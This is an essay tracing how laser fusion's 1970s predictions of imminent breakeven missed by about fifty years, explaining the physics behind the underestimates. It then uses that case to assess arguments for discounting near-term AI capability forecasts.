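# The fifty-year delay of laser fusion ignition as a guide to AI capability forecasts

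## Laser fusion, ignition and the argument from its delay

Inertial confinement fusion releases nuclear energy by compressing and heating a tiny fuel pellet so fast that it fuses before it flies apart. Most experimenters use lasers to compress the pellet, so the method is often called laser fusion. In 1972 and 1973, some physicists in the field and one company predicted that laser fusion would soon produce as much energy as the lasers put into the fuel. Nobody achieved this until 5 December 2022, when a team at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a building-sized laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, got 3.15 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from a target that had received 2.05 MJ of laser light.

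Researchers and companies now predict large advances in AI within a few years. If capable physicists could be so wrong about laser fusion ignition, which was delayed by fifty years, perhaps everyone should trust the AI predictions less. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of the physics, partly because people easily confuse the milestone that laser fusion reached in 2022 with others that it did not reach that year.

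### How a laser implosion works

The fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei fuse to produce a neutron, which carries off about four fifths of the energy, and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, which carries the rest. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse at a useful rate only in extremely hot fuel, which loses energy quickly by radiating X-rays. *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and Adams, 2022) puts the temperature at which fusion heating balances this radiation at about 50 million degrees Celsius. The fuel also loses heat by conduction, so in practice it must be hotter.

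A laser shot tries to reach those conditions within billionths of a second. The target is a hollow capsule about two millimetres across, lined with frozen fuel. Energy from the laser heats the capsule's outer surface, which vaporises and blows outward. The recoil drives the rest of the shell inward, much as exhaust drives a rocket. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024), which describes the December 2022 experiment, reports that shells of this kind reach 380 to 400 kilometres per second and squeeze the cold fuel to between 1,000 and 2,000 times its starting density. As the shell slows against the rising pressure, its kinetic energy turns into heat at the centre, and fusion starts in this small hot spot. The alpha particles stop in the dense fuel around it and heat that fuel, and the burn spreads outward until the capsule blows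 apart.

Laser fusion compresses the fuel as well as heating it because compression lets more of the fuel fuse before the pellet flies apart. Only the pellet's own inertia holds it together. If a milligram of liquid fuel, a drop about a millimetre across, is heated to fusion temperature without compression, only around a thousandth of it fuses before the drop disperses. Squeezing the same drop to a tenth of its diameter raises its density a thousandfold, and fusion speeds up in proportion. The smaller drop also disperses ten times faster, so the net improvement is a factor of a hundred. About a tenth of the fuel then burns, releasing some 30 MJ.

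By the same reasoning, compression reduces the energy needed. The fraction of fuel that burns depends roughly on the areal density, ρR, which is the fuel's density multiplied by its radius. The mass of a sphere is proportional to ρR³, which equals (ρR)³/ρ². If ρR is held fixed, so that the same fraction burns, the mass of fuel falls with the square of the density. Doubling the density cuts the fuel, and the energy needed to heat it, to a quarter. A thousandfold compression cuts both by a factor of a million. In principle, compression therefore reduces fusion from the scale of a bomb to one that a laser might be able to ignite.

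The laser's energy requirement falls further because it does not have to heat all of the fuel. Compressing cold fuel takes much less energy than heating it, and in hot-spot ignition, as Abu-Shawareb and colleagues explain, the implosion initially heats only about a tenth of the fuel, and alpha particles then heat the rest. This heating also depends on compression. An alpha particle travels about a centimetre in fuel at liquid density, far enough to escape a millimetre drop, but it stops within about a hundredth of a millimetre in fuel a thousand times denser.

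Experimenters have two ways of delivering the energy. In direct drive, the laser beams strike the capsule. This wastes less energy, but the beams have to light the capsule very evenly, because small irregularities grow as the shell collapses. In indirect drive, the capsule sits inside a small metal cylinder called a hohlraum. The beams heat the cylinder's inner wall, which gives off X-rays that heat the capsule more evenly than the beams could. The drawback is low coupling efficiency, meaning that only a small share of the laser energy ends up in the compressed fuel. NIF uses indirect drive. Its 2021 experiments used up to 1.9 MJ of laser light, of which only about 20 kilojoules (kJ), or roughly one per cent, became kinetic energy of the fuel.

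### Ignition, gain and breakeven

Ignition is the point at which fusion reactions heat the fuel faster than it loses heat. The losses include X-rays, conduction and, once the fuel starts to expand, the work it does pushing outward. When heating exceeds these losses for long enough, the temperature rise becomes self-reinforcing.

Target gain is the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered to the target, and breakeven is a target gain of one. Gain is calculated from total energy over the whole shot, whereas ignition depends on whether the power heating the fuel exceeds the power it loses at a given moment.

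A shot can meet the Lawson criterion without producing more energy than the lasers deliver, and one did on 8 August 2021. NIF's lasers delivered 1.92 MJ and the fuel released 1.37 MJ, a gain of 0.72. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues checked the shot against nine formulations of the criterion, a heat-balance test that descends from work by J. D. Lawson in 1955, and it passed them all. It did not meet the definition of ignition that a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences adopted in 1997, which requires a target gain above one. The American programme has often used the word in that sense since, partly for a practical reason, as physicists developed good methods for judging the heat balance of an implosion only in the past decade or so. In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) therefore date hot-spot ignition to August 2021 and ignition by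 the Academy's definition to December 2022.

The choice of denominator can change the length of the delay far more than sixteen months, which matter little over fifty years. For the same August 2021 shot, Abu-Shawareb and colleagues also calculated a capsule gain of 5.8, which counts only the energy the capsule absorbed as input, and a fuel gain of about 76, which counts only the energy that reached the fuel. A claim that year that fusion had returned more energy than went in could have been right or wrong, depending on which input was counted. The 1970s forecasts concerned laser energy, so target gain is the fair measure for them.

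The dates of Livermore's lasers and early work come from *The Future of Ignition* (2025), an article in the laboratory's own magazine, S&TR.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1960–62 | After the invention of the laser in 1960, John Nuckolls, Ray Kidder and others at Livermore develop the first concepts |
| 1972 | Nuckolls and colleagues publish the case for laser compression in *Nature* |
| 1977 | Shiva, a 20-beam laser, delivers 10.2 kJ of infrared light |
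| By 1986 | Nova, more than ten times as powerful as Shiva, is in service |
| 1997 | Livermore breaks ground on NIF, a 192-beam laser with a design energy of 1.8 MJ |
| 8 August 2021 | NIF: 1.37 MJ out for 1.92 MJ in, gain 0.72 |
| 5 December 2022 | NIF: 3.15 MJ out for 2.05 MJ in, gain 1.5, the first shot past breakeven |
| 7 April 2025 | NIF: 8.6 MJ out for 2.08 MJ in, gain 4.13, the record yield |

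The record shot of April 2025 used almost the same laser energy as the shot of December 2022 and released nearly three times as much fusion energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) credits a better-made target and improved laser delivery; an earlier test of the same design had reached a gain of 2.4. S&TR describes a threshold effect in which a small improvement in the target or the laser can multiply the yield when a shot is close to ignition. A programme can therefore stay far below breakeven for years and then pass it by a wide margin after modest changes.

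No one appears to have beaten the 2025 figure since. *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) still gave 8.6 MJ as the record in March 2026. A month earlier, NIF's director had reported increased damage to the laser's optics and a temporary limit on its energy (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). The laboratory has lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ while it refurbishes the equipment. It also plans an upgrade to 2.6 MJ, which it expects to make yields above 30 MJ possible.

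A power plant would need far more than breakeven, which ignores the electricity used to run the laser. NIF used about 300 MJ to make the 2.05 MJ pulse of December 2022, and the shot released about one per cent of that as fusion energy. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) therefore distinguish several ratios in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. Scientific gain, for laser fusion, is the same as target gain. Wall-plug gain divides the fusion energy by the electricity taken from the grid. Engineering gain compares the electricity a plant sends out with the electricity it uses to run itself, and it must be well above zero before the plant can sell power. They estimate that practical laser fusion would probably need a target gain of 100 or more, about 24 times the present record.

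A plant would also have to exceed breakeven continuously and at a tolerable price, whereas NIF had done so eight times in all by late May 2025. So a physicist who forecast breakeven and a company that forecast fusion electricity were predicting different things, and only the physicist's prediction has come true.

### The argument from the delay

At a meeting in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series*, Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recalled that Nuckolls had originally expected about 1,000 joules of laser energy to be enough. The shot that passed breakeven used two million. Budil also repeated the field's old joke that fusion is always thirty years away, but said it no longer holds. The moderator, Kat Duffy, who works on technology policy, said that everyone she knows remembers the end of 2022 for the release of ChatGPT instead. That release, which set off a run of predictions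 about what AI would do next, came within a week of the shot that ended fusion's fifty-year wait.

Applying a lesson from fusion to AI requires an AI equivalent of breakeven, which is a number that an experiment either reaches or doesn't. A capability milestone is a stated task or level of performance that an AI system either has or has not reached by a given date. An example is "By the end of 2028 an AI system will do this task, to this standard, on this test." "AI will transform medicine" does not qualify, because two people could watch the same decade and disagree about whether it had happened.

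Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster who gives 80 per cent to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about eighty of them occur. If only fifty occur, the forecaster was overconfident, and a sensible listener would lower the forecaster's future probabilities. Many public predictions about AI and fusion give no probability. "Within a few years" might mean 60 per cent or 95, so the listener has to estimate the intended probability before adjusting it.

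The marking down is a discount, meaning a reduction in the probability that a milestone arrives by its claimed date. Someone who hears a laboratory give a milestone a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, and who settles on 45 per cent, has applied a discount of 15 percentage points. Most of those points may go to 2029 and later rather than to "never". The fusion case fits that pattern, since breakeven eventually came.

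With those terms in place, the argument has four premises:

1. Experts gave near-term forecasts of laser fusion that missed by decades.
2. The miss had an identifiable cause.
3. Current claims about AI capabilities share that cause, or belong to the same class of forecasts.
4. One such case justifies a discount of some size.

Therefore people should discount near-term claims about AI capabilities.

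The opening premise is a historical claim. Its truth depends on who made the forecasts, which milestone they meant, what date they gave and how sure they said they were. It also depends on whether they spoke for their field or only for themselves, because "experts" can mean a few enthusiasts or a consensus.

The premise about why the forecasts were wrong can be narrow or broad. The narrow version is that the forecasters may have got particular facts about lasers and hot plasma wrong. This gives no reason to expect the same mistake in AI forecasts, which don't depend on those facts. The broad version is that they may have trusted a simple model under conditions that nobody had yet tested. This applies easily to AI, but it also describes plenty of forecasts that turned out well.

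The third premise contains an "or", and its two halves need different evidence. To show a shared cause, one has to examine how people actually make AI forecasts and find the same fault there. Membership of the same class can be shown with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate for a new one, such as confident short-range predictions by people who were building the technology. This doesn't require explaining the fault, so the second premise becomes unnecessary, and laser fusion carries no more weight than any other case in the class.

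The last premise is easy to grant as worded because it doesn't specify the size of the discount. A cut from 60 per cent to 59 would count, and so would a cut from 60 to 10. A government deciding whether to prepare for a milestone by 2028 would act the same way after the smaller cut but might well shelve its plans after the larger one.

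## What fusion scientists predicted between 1960 and 1973

The founders of laser fusion had megajoule estimates before they had a kilojoule one. Nuckolls's first calculation, in 1960, used several megajoules, and Kidder's estimates had climbed to 3 MJ by 1966. The later kilojoule figure described what a perfect implosion could do, but people soon treated it as what a real one would need. The popular account reverses this order, saying that the founders first thought a kilojoule of laser light would be enough and only later discovered that they needed megajoules. Budil's remark about what Nuckolls originally expected fits that account.

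### Energy estimates before 1972

Ray Kidder led Livermore's first laser fusion programme, from 1962 to 1972. He made his first estimate in the autumn of 1961, about a year after the first laser worked. He recalls in *Laser Fusion* (Kidder, 2006) a rough calculation that a pulse of at least 100 kJ, lasting less than ten billionths of a second, might compress and ignite a little fuel. In April 1962 he visited the Hughes laboratory in California, where Theodore Maiman had built the first laser, and asked whether anything ruled out such a large pulse, but nobody could name a basic obstacle.

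In October 1963 Livermore described the programme to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency then in charge of American nuclear research. The laboratory repeated the 100 kJ figure and admitted that such a laser was far beyond the state of the art. It saw no reason why someone could not eventually build one, but the passage that Kidder reprints gives no date.

Better calculations raised the estimate of the energy needed for ignition. A computer simulation in August 1964 gave at least 500 kJ for ignition and a gain of five, and another in 1966 gave 3 MJ. The estimate had grown thirtyfold in about five years, and lasers at the time delivered a few joules.

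The 3 MJ figure is less cautious than it looks, because Kidder's one-dimensional program tracked only distance from the centre and so assumed a perfectly round implosion. Nuckolls (2007), in *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF*, adds that the 1964 calculation also left out plasma physics. Kidder's targets seem to have needed so much energy partly because the laser had to drive inward both the fuel and the metal shell around it.

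John Nuckolls, who designed nuclear weapons at Livermore and became its director in 1988, used a different method and also got a figure in megajoules. In early 1960, before anyone had built a laser, he simulated the implosion of a milligram of fuel inside a hohlraum. *Early Steps Toward Inertial Fusion Energy (IFE)* (Nuckolls, 1998) reports that the simulation produced 50 MJ of fusion energy for an input of about 5 MJ.

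Nuckolls was still giving figures of that size more than a decade later. In late 1971 and early 1972 he briefed the AEC's commissioners and the President's Scientific Advisory Committee, who had asked for a new evaluation of laser fusion. By his own account, he told them that several megajoules of laser energy would be enough for a high-gain target using indirect drive, and that direct drive with a laser of about 100 kJ might be a high-risk alternative.

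### The kilojoule calculation

The low figure seems to have started with Keith Brueckner, a physicist on leave from the University of California, San Diego, who led the scientific work at KMS Fusion, a small company in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Nuckolls and his colleagues learned of Brueckner's estimate that a one-kilojoule laser pulse could release a kilojoule of fusion energy, and their own rough estimates agreed. They then used LASNEX, Livermore's laser fusion code, to simulate the performance limit of the simplest target they could think of, a bare droplet of fuel lit directly by the laser. They found that a kilojoule of absorbed light could produce up to a kilojoule of fusion energy.

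These simulations assumed a perfectly spherical implosion, a laser pulse that rose in exactly the right way, and a wavelength short enough to avoid some known problems with the plasma. Nuckolls later wrote that the result was very sensitive to instabilities that physicists did not fully understand and to the limitations of real lasers.

Roundness mattered so much because the droplet had to shrink so far. The simulations compressed the fuel to about 10,000 times its liquid density, which makes its radius more than twenty times smaller. A bump that is negligible on the original droplet can be as big as the whole compressed droplet. In their August 1973 article *Laser-induced thermonuclear fusion*, Nuckolls, Emmett and Wood worked out that every part of the surface would have to move inward at the same speed to within a few per cent. They expected to heat the target evenly to within 10 or 20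 per cent, and relied on the hot gas around the droplet to smooth the remaining error to less than one per cent. They therefore had a theoretical reason to think the problem manageable, but they acknowledged that no experiment had yet confirmed their predicted gains.

The AEC let Livermore publish the droplet calculations in 1972. Nuckolls and three colleagues, Lowell Wood, Albert Thiessen and George Zimmerman, presented them at a conference in Montreal in May, and *Nature* printed their paper, *Laser Compression of Matter to Super-High Densities*, on 15 September. As Kidder quotes the paper, less than a kilojoule of light would be enough for breakeven "if optimally employed". Sixty kilojoules would give a thirtyfold gain.

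*AEC opens up on laser fusion implosion concept* (Physics Today, August 1972) reported Brueckner's claim that the KMS and Livermore codes agreed to within 10 to 20 per cent. Carl Haussmann, who headed Livermore's laser effort, found the agreement surprising because the physical details of the two calculations differed. Both groups had assumed a perfect sphere, so neither code could reveal an error caused by that assumption, and their agreement was weaker support for the estimate than it appeared. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), Brueckner said that KMS hadn't realised how heavily its results depended on symmetry, and that the kilojoule figure had been wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

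Los Alamos, the other main American weapons laboratory, was more guarded. Keith Boyer, who ran its laser fusion programme, told Physics Today that typical estimates of the energy needed ran from a kilojoule to a megajoule. The figure depended on how precisely experimenters could meet the requirements and on how the target absorbed and carried energy.

Secrecy helped make the low estimate the best known. Until late 1971, classification rules barred Livermore's physicists from discussing high compression in public. Nuckolls argued to the AEC that work on a bare droplet, with no hohlraum, revealed nothing about weapons, and the AEC agreed to release most of it. Indirect drive, the subject of his several-megajoule estimate, stayed secret until 1980. Outsiders therefore learned about the target that in theory needed the least energy years before they could read about the type that eventually passed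 breakeven.

The last column of the table compares each estimate with the 2.05 MJ that NIF's lasers delivered in December 2022.

| Date | Who | Laser energy | For what | Compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–62 | Kidder | At least 100 kJ | Ignition | About 20 times too low |
| 1964 | Kidder | At least 500 kJ | Ignition and a gain of five | About 4 times too low |
| 1966 | Kidder | 3 MJ | Ignition and a modest gain | About 1.5 times too high |
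| 1971–72 | Nuckolls | Several MJ | High gain, indirect drive | Too high for breakeven, but meant for a higher gain |
| 1971–72 | Nuckolls | About 100 kJ | High-risk alternative, direct drive | About 20 times too low |
| August 1972 | Boyer | 1 kJ to 1 MJ | Laser implosion in general | 2 to 2,000 times too low |
| September 1972 | Nuckolls, Wood, Thiessen and Zimmerman | Under 1 kJ | Breakeven in an ideal implosion | More than 2,000 times too low, if read as a requirement |

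### How a best case became a date

The qualification in the last row matters because the Nature paper's figure was a best-case bound. The least laser energy that gives breakeven depends on how round the implosion is, how evenly it is lit, and how much of the light the fuel absorbs. The bound is the energy that would be enough if all of these were perfect. Real implosions are worse, so the bound is mainly useful for ruling out laser energies that are too low. If a perfect implosion of a droplet needs nearly a kilojoule, nobody should expect a ten-joule laser to reach breakeven with one. The 2022 result doesn't contradict the bound, since 2.05 MJ is more than a kilojoule.

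An energy requirement is the energy needed for the implosions that experimenters can produce. Calculating it requires knowing how far those implosions fall short of perfect, which nobody knew in 1972. Forecasting a date requires knowing both the energy requirement and when someone will have a large enough laser and good enough targets.

People often dropped these distinctions. In a talk titled *Lasers and Inertial Confinement Fusion in the United States* (McCrory, 2009), the head of the University of Rochester's laser laboratory summarised the Nature paper as predicting that under a kilojoule of laser light "would be required". The summary omitted the paper's condition that the light be optimally employed, and so lost the distinction between the least energy that could possibly work and the energy an experimenter should plan for.

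The first dated prediction appeared in *Newsweek* on 31 January 1972. The magazine reported that Wood and Nuckolls thought a Soviet team under Nikolai Basov was "likely" to reach breakeven within the next year, slightly ahead of the Americans. Kidder's history reproduces the passage, but the wording looks like the magazine's paraphrase, so it is hard to tell how firmly the two men put it.

The date makes sense if breakeven needed only a kilojoule, because Basov's group in Moscow would then have been close to achieving it. Its laser already produced 1,300 joules in a 16-nanosecond pulse, or 600 joules in 2 nanoseconds, according to Physics Today, which judged the group to be two or three years ahead of everyone else in large lasers. But if breakeven needed a megajoule, the group was short by a factor of roughly a thousand.

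A briefing that Nuckolls gave the government that winter may explain the remark. He says he was unsure how far the Soviet programme had got, so he put a limit on that uncertainty by speculating about what might be possible if everything worked as predicted and funding rose quickly. It made sense to estimate this best case, because a government wants to know the most a rival could have achieved. But if the *Newsweek* prediction grew out of the same exercise, a best case for the Soviets had become a prediction of what they would probably do.

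The 1973 article by Nuckolls and colleagues also contains both an upper bound and a forecast. In a panel on the physics, they call their predicted gains "probably upper limits to what can be achieved". On the next page, they write that breakeven "will be achieved" with the 10 kJ laser that Livermore was then designing. They give no year for breakeven, though they expect the crucial experiments in the mid-1970s.

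The two statements can be reconciled. A 10 kJ laser has ten times the energy of the ideal case, and the authors may have thought that this margin would cover whatever went wrong. But they don't argue for it, and it was far too small. Shiva, the laser they were describing, reached 10 kJ in 1977 and did not come close to breakeven. The 2022 shot used about 200 times as much laser energy as Shiva.

### KMS Fusion

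KMS made the boldest dated predictions. Its founder, Keeve Siegel, was a physicist and businessman who also chaired the parent company, KMS Industries. In a statement for the Congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy, reported by Physics Today in August 1972, Siegel said that a significantly larger effort could deliver a "proof of principle" in about three years. He defined this as getting more energy from fusion than was put into the laser. Taken literally, that is much harder than breakeven, because glass lasers of the time turned only about 0.1 per cent of their input energy into light, which meant a target gain of about a thousand would have been needed. Clarence Larson, an AEC commissioner, replied that the AEC thought that timescale unlikely.

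KMS was then paying for its own research and hoped to spend $50 million over four years. It expected to have a 2 kJ laser and begin fusion tests by early spring 1973. Brueckner had estimated that breakeven would take about 1 kJ, half the planned laser's energy. In a report dated 10 August 1973, KMS Industries told its shareholders it had predicted to the AEC that it would reach breakeven before 31 December of that year, a date it went on to miss. The source for the report passage is Kidder, who quoted it as early as 1979 in *Consequences of Intensity Constraints on Inertial Confinement Fusion*.

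On 13 May 1974 the company announced that it had detected neutrons from pellets imploded by its laser. Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974) reported that the group had used some pellets of deuterium and others of deuterium and tritium, and believed the neutrons came from fusion. Time quoted the company as calling its work a "definitive step" towards taming thermonuclear fusion.

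Neutrons show that some fusion has happened, but one reaction between deuterium and tritium releases less than three trillionths of a joule. Breakeven with a kilojoule of laser light would take about 350 trillion reactions in a single shot. Wikipedia's biography of the KMS founder, *Kip Siegel*, puts the company's result more than ten million times short of net energy. Basov's group had already reported more than a million laser-made neutrons, so the new evidence KMS could offer was that the neutrons came from an implosion. But the KMS forecast had assumed a different kind of implosion. Nuckolls says that the KMS shots compressed the fuel only to low density, as Livermore's codes had correctly predicted.

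Brueckner left the company in 1974. In his interview with Wellerstein, he explained that KMS's implosions should have ignited the fuel according to the company's own calculations, but didn't. By then he thought the theory was missing something important. Siegel died in March 1975 while testifying to Congress.

KMS needed investors, as AI companies do now, which gave it reasons to sound confident that had little to do with physics. The New York Sun's *The Hottest Story Ever Told?*, by a journalist who covered the company in the early 1970s, describes how its stock soared after it announced that it could make a working fusion reactor within five years. Scientists allied with the government were sceptical at the time. Money cannot fully explain the confidence, because Brueckner, by his own account, invested his time but none of his own money, and Livermore's physicists had reached the same one-kilojoule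 estimate on government salaries.

The expected date moved later after KMS missed it, but it was still only a few years away. In June 1975, Science News asked in the headline of a feature, *Laser Fusion* (1975), whether breakeven would come within three years.

### The argument over a ten-kilojoule laser

In 1971 and 1972 Nuckolls and Wood proposed that Livermore make a 10 kJ laser its priority. Livermore's best neodymium-glass laser at the time delivered about 100 joules in a short pulse. Nuckolls says that the kilojoule simulations and the reports of Soviet implosion experiments gave the proposal a "strong impetus".

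A best-case bound is reasonable in such an argument. If a perfect implosion had needed a megajoule, a 10 kJ laser would have had no chance of breakeven. The calculation did not rule out success, which was a reason to try, but it gave no probability of success. The 1973 article's confident sentence about breakeven went well beyond the calculation. It directly follows a sentence about the President's budget, then before Congress, which included a request for the laser's funding.

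Kidder argued for going slowly, and Edward Teller, who co-founded Livermore and helped invent the hydrogen bomb, supported him at first. They said physicists understood too little about high-power lasers and how intense light affects matter. The light might damage the laser's glass. The hot plasma around the target might reflect much of the light, or transfer its energy to fast electrons that would heat the fuel too early. Livermore's experiments had already shown signs of such electrons in 1971.

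Kidder also questioned the benefit of compression. The energy saving would vanish if the share of laser energy that went into compressing the fuel fell quickly enough as the density rose. The kilojoule estimate relied on compression of about 10,000-fold, so an efficiency that fell with density would have made the estimate much too low.

Teller had been doubtful for some years. Kidder recalls a small meeting, which he dates to 1967, where a colleague was explaining how laser light makes waves in plasma grow out of control. Teller interrupted to ask whether laser fusion involved real plasma physics. When the speaker said yes, Teller replied that laser fusion would never work. He later made predictable implosion experiments a condition of backing a faster programme. By 1972 he supported building the laser, and in 1973 Nuckolls and colleagues quoted him as believing that the effort would succeed.

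Nuckolls and Wood agreed the uncertainties were large but thought only large experiments would settle them. They also argued that, over ten years, the whole laser fusion programme would cost several times as much as a 10 kJ laser, so it was better to build the laser early and learn from it. Haussmann added that large lasers would be useful for weapons research and for separating isotopes whether or not fusion worked. Livermore's management decided to build the laser.

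None of these arguments depended on breakeven being close. A physicist could think breakeven unlikely at 10 kJ and still support building the laser as the quickest way to find out, so the decision to build it is weak evidence of what Livermore's physicists as a group expected. The public forecasts were a separate matter. Nuckolls later listed the declassification of "optimistic calculations" among the forces behind the field's expansion in the early 1970s, along with the rise of KMS, better lasers, the energy crisis and reports from the Soviet Union.

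### How far the first premise holds

Much of this history comes from two men who took opposite sides in it. Nuckolls calls himself an optimistic proponent of fusion energy. Kidder ran the programme that the faster one replaced, and he chose which of his opponents' predictions to reprint. Both wrote their histories after Livermore had settled on a laser of one to two megajoules for NIF, when it was clear which old estimates looked good. The 1966 figure and the advice Nuckolls gave the AEC rest mainly on their authors' recollections, whereas the kilojoule estimate was in print from 1972. Larson's doubts and the wide Los Alamos range appeared in a magazine in August 1972, before the Nature paper came out, so Kidder did not invent the disagreement afterwards.

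With that caution, some people did expect breakeven about fifty years before it happened. Wood and Nuckolls, if *Newsweek* reported them fairly, expected the Soviets to reach it by early 1973, and KMS expected to reach it by the end of that year. NIF reached it about fifty years after the first date and 49 years after the second. These people were well informed, and at least three of them (Nuckolls, Wood and Brueckner) had worked on the calculations themselves. It is harder to say how overconfident they were, because none of them gave a probability.

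Experts were divided over the kilojoule estimate, and the doubters included the head of Livermore's own programme, so the premise does not hold for experts in general. Kidder's 1966 estimate of 3 MJ was far closer to the eventual answer than the 1972 estimate. It was about 50% more than the laser energy NIF used in 2022, and it assumed a gain of about five, not far above NIF's record of 4.13.

Some of that closeness was probably luck. Kidder's simulation used direct drive and a perfectly round implosion, while NIF uses indirect drive and its implosions are imperfect, so errors in different directions may have cancelled out. Kidder also did not stick to the figure. In 1979, after mocking the "sanguine predictions" of the early 1970s, Kidder reported that current estimates put breakeven at 100 to 400 kJ, which a planned Livermore laser would supply in the early 1980s. Those estimates were still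 at least five times too low. Teller's "never" was too pessimistic. The sceptics were right that a kilojoule would not be enough, but none of them is on record as expecting a fifty-year wait.

A careful outsider could have discounted the forecasts without knowing any of this. The issue of Physics Today that published Siegel's three-year claim also included the AEC's doubts about it, an energy range spanning a factor of a thousand, and the news that nobody had yet observed a laser-driven implosion.

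## Why ignition needed far more laser energy than predicted

Before *Nature* published the kilojoule estimate in September 1972, physicists had already described most of the problems that made it too low. They knew that laser light might deliver less of its energy to the fuel than a simulation assumed, and that a real implosion would be slower and less even than an ideal one, but they did not know how large these differences would be. The energy needed for ignition depends so steeply on them that the estimate had risen about a thousandfold by 1990.

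### Where the laser energy goes

The start of a laser pulse turns the target's surface into plasma, a gas of free electrons and atomic nuclei, and the rest of the pulse has to deliver its energy through that gas. Ideally, the light shakes the electrons, which bump into nuclei and turn the shaking into heat. But the big glass lasers of the 1970s produced infrared light, which can penetrate only fairly thin plasma. Kidder explains that electrons in plasma this thin hardly collide at fusion temperatures, and intense light sets off waves in the plasma instead.

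Some of these waves scatter the light back out. The scattered light strengthens the waves, which then scatter more light, so the loss grows quickly above a certain intensity. According to Nuckolls, when Livermore's physicists were deciding how to arrange Shiva's beams, they expected a target lit directly by intense infrared light to absorb only about 20 per cent of it.

Waves also accelerate some electrons to very high energies. In Livermore's 1971 experiments, these "hot" electrons behaved as though they were at least five, and perhaps fifty, times hotter than the plasma around them. Their energy does little to drive the shell inward, and they can penetrate to the fuel and heat it before the shell has compressed it. Warm fuel pushes back harder than cold fuel, so the same implosion compresses it less.

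Even when the plasma absorbs the light properly, too little heat may reach the solid shell. The light heats the outer plasma, some way from the shell, and electrons have to carry that heat inward before it can vaporise anything. In 1973 the physicist R. J. Bickerton pointed out that a strong flow of heat might create sound waves that obstruct it, cutting the largest possible flow by a factor of about 60. Kidder reported that by 1979 experiments were consistent with an obstruction of that size.

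A hotter outer plasma would carry more heat. But this plasma also drives the shell as exhaust drives a rocket, and hotter exhaust moves faster. Exhaust that moves much faster than the rocket carries off most of the energy, so efficient propulsion needs a cooler plasma. Kidder calculated that with infrared light, the needs of heat transport and efficient propulsion become incompatible at an absorbed intensity of about 85 trillion watts per square centimetre. Above that, less than a tenth of the absorbed energy would end up in the fuel. John Lindl, who led target design at Livermore for much of this period, writes in *Development of the indirect-drive approach to inertial confinement fusion* (1995) that the kilojoule estimate had assumed intensities roughly a thousand times higher.

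The remaining losses come from asymmetry in the implosion. If one side of the shell moves inward faster than the other, some of the shell's energy sloshes the fuel around instead of compressing and heating it. Lindl puts the tolerable variation in speed around the shell at about one per cent, stricter than the few per cent that Nuckolls and colleagues had allowed in 1973. Laser beams in the mid-1970s were far too patchy to meet either limit by shining directly on the capsule.

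Small bumps on the shell also cause problems because they grow. If water rests on top of oil, any ripple between them grows until the water falls through in fingers. This is the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, which occurs whenever a light fluid pushes on a dense one, as hot plasma pushes on the shell in an implosion. The bumps can break up the shell, or mix cold fuel into the hot spot and quench it. They also limit the implosion's speed, because a thinner shell moves faster under the same pressure but breaks up sooner.

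Vaporisation slows the instability's growth by stripping material from the bumps as they form, and the size of this effect matters in practice. Lindl writes that the 1972 paper used a "very optimistic model" of the instability. By 1974 Livermore's own code predicted much faster growth for directly lit targets.

### Why modest losses called for a much larger laser

None of these losses looks capable, alone, of turning a kilojoule into a megajoule. A laser that wastes half its energy ought to need replacing with one twice as big. Kidder showed in 1979 why that intuition fails. In his model, the laser energy needed to reach a given target gain varies with the coupling efficiency ε, the share of laser energy that ends up in the compressed fuel, as

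W ∝ 1/ε^3.4

Halving the efficiency multiplies the required energy by 2^3.4, or about ten.

The large exponent comes from two effects that multiply. If the efficiency halves, the fuel receives half as much energy per joule of laser light, so to break even it must release twice as much fusion energy per joule it receives. In Kidder's model, this yield per joule grows only as roughly the 0.42 power of the energy in the fuel, so doubling it takes about 5.3 times as much energy in the fuel. Delivering each joule at half the efficiency also takes twice as much laser light, which brings the total to about 10.6 times the original laser energy.

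If coupling efficiency falls to a quarter of what was expected, the required energy rises about a hundredfold. Kidder's paper reports a revision of the same size. Some physicists had predicted breakeven with a kilojoule in 1973, but by the time of the paper it was thought to need at least 100 kJ. The match is only an illustration, because Kidder does not say that efficiency fell by that much, and nobody had a good measurement of it.

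He attributes the higher energy requirement to a limit on the intensity of the light. In his model, the minimum energy for ignition is inversely proportional to the square of the power delivered per unit area of the shell. With a coupling efficiency of five per cent, igniting the fuel with a kilojoule of laser light would take more than 10,000 trillion watts per square centimetre. If hot electrons and other plasma effects kept the useful intensity below 300 trillion, about thirty times less, ignition would need at least a megajoule. With the right intensity limit, a short calculation in a 1979 paper therefore already gave an energy of the right order of magnitude. The same paper still repeated the lower breakeven estimates current at the time. Its assumed coupling efficiency was also optimistic, since NIF later achieved only about one per cent.

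Lindl explains the revision in terms of the shell's speed. In detailed simulations, the minimum energy for ignition falls as roughly the fifth power of that speed, so a fourfold increase would cut a megajoule to a kilojoule. Weaker light produces less pressure and a slower shell, and the Rayleigh–Taylor instability prevents designers from compensating with a thinner shell. Lindl concludes that these two limits hold the speed to between 300 and 400 kilometres per second. Kidder's explanation is largely the same, except that the steep dependence is on a different quantity.

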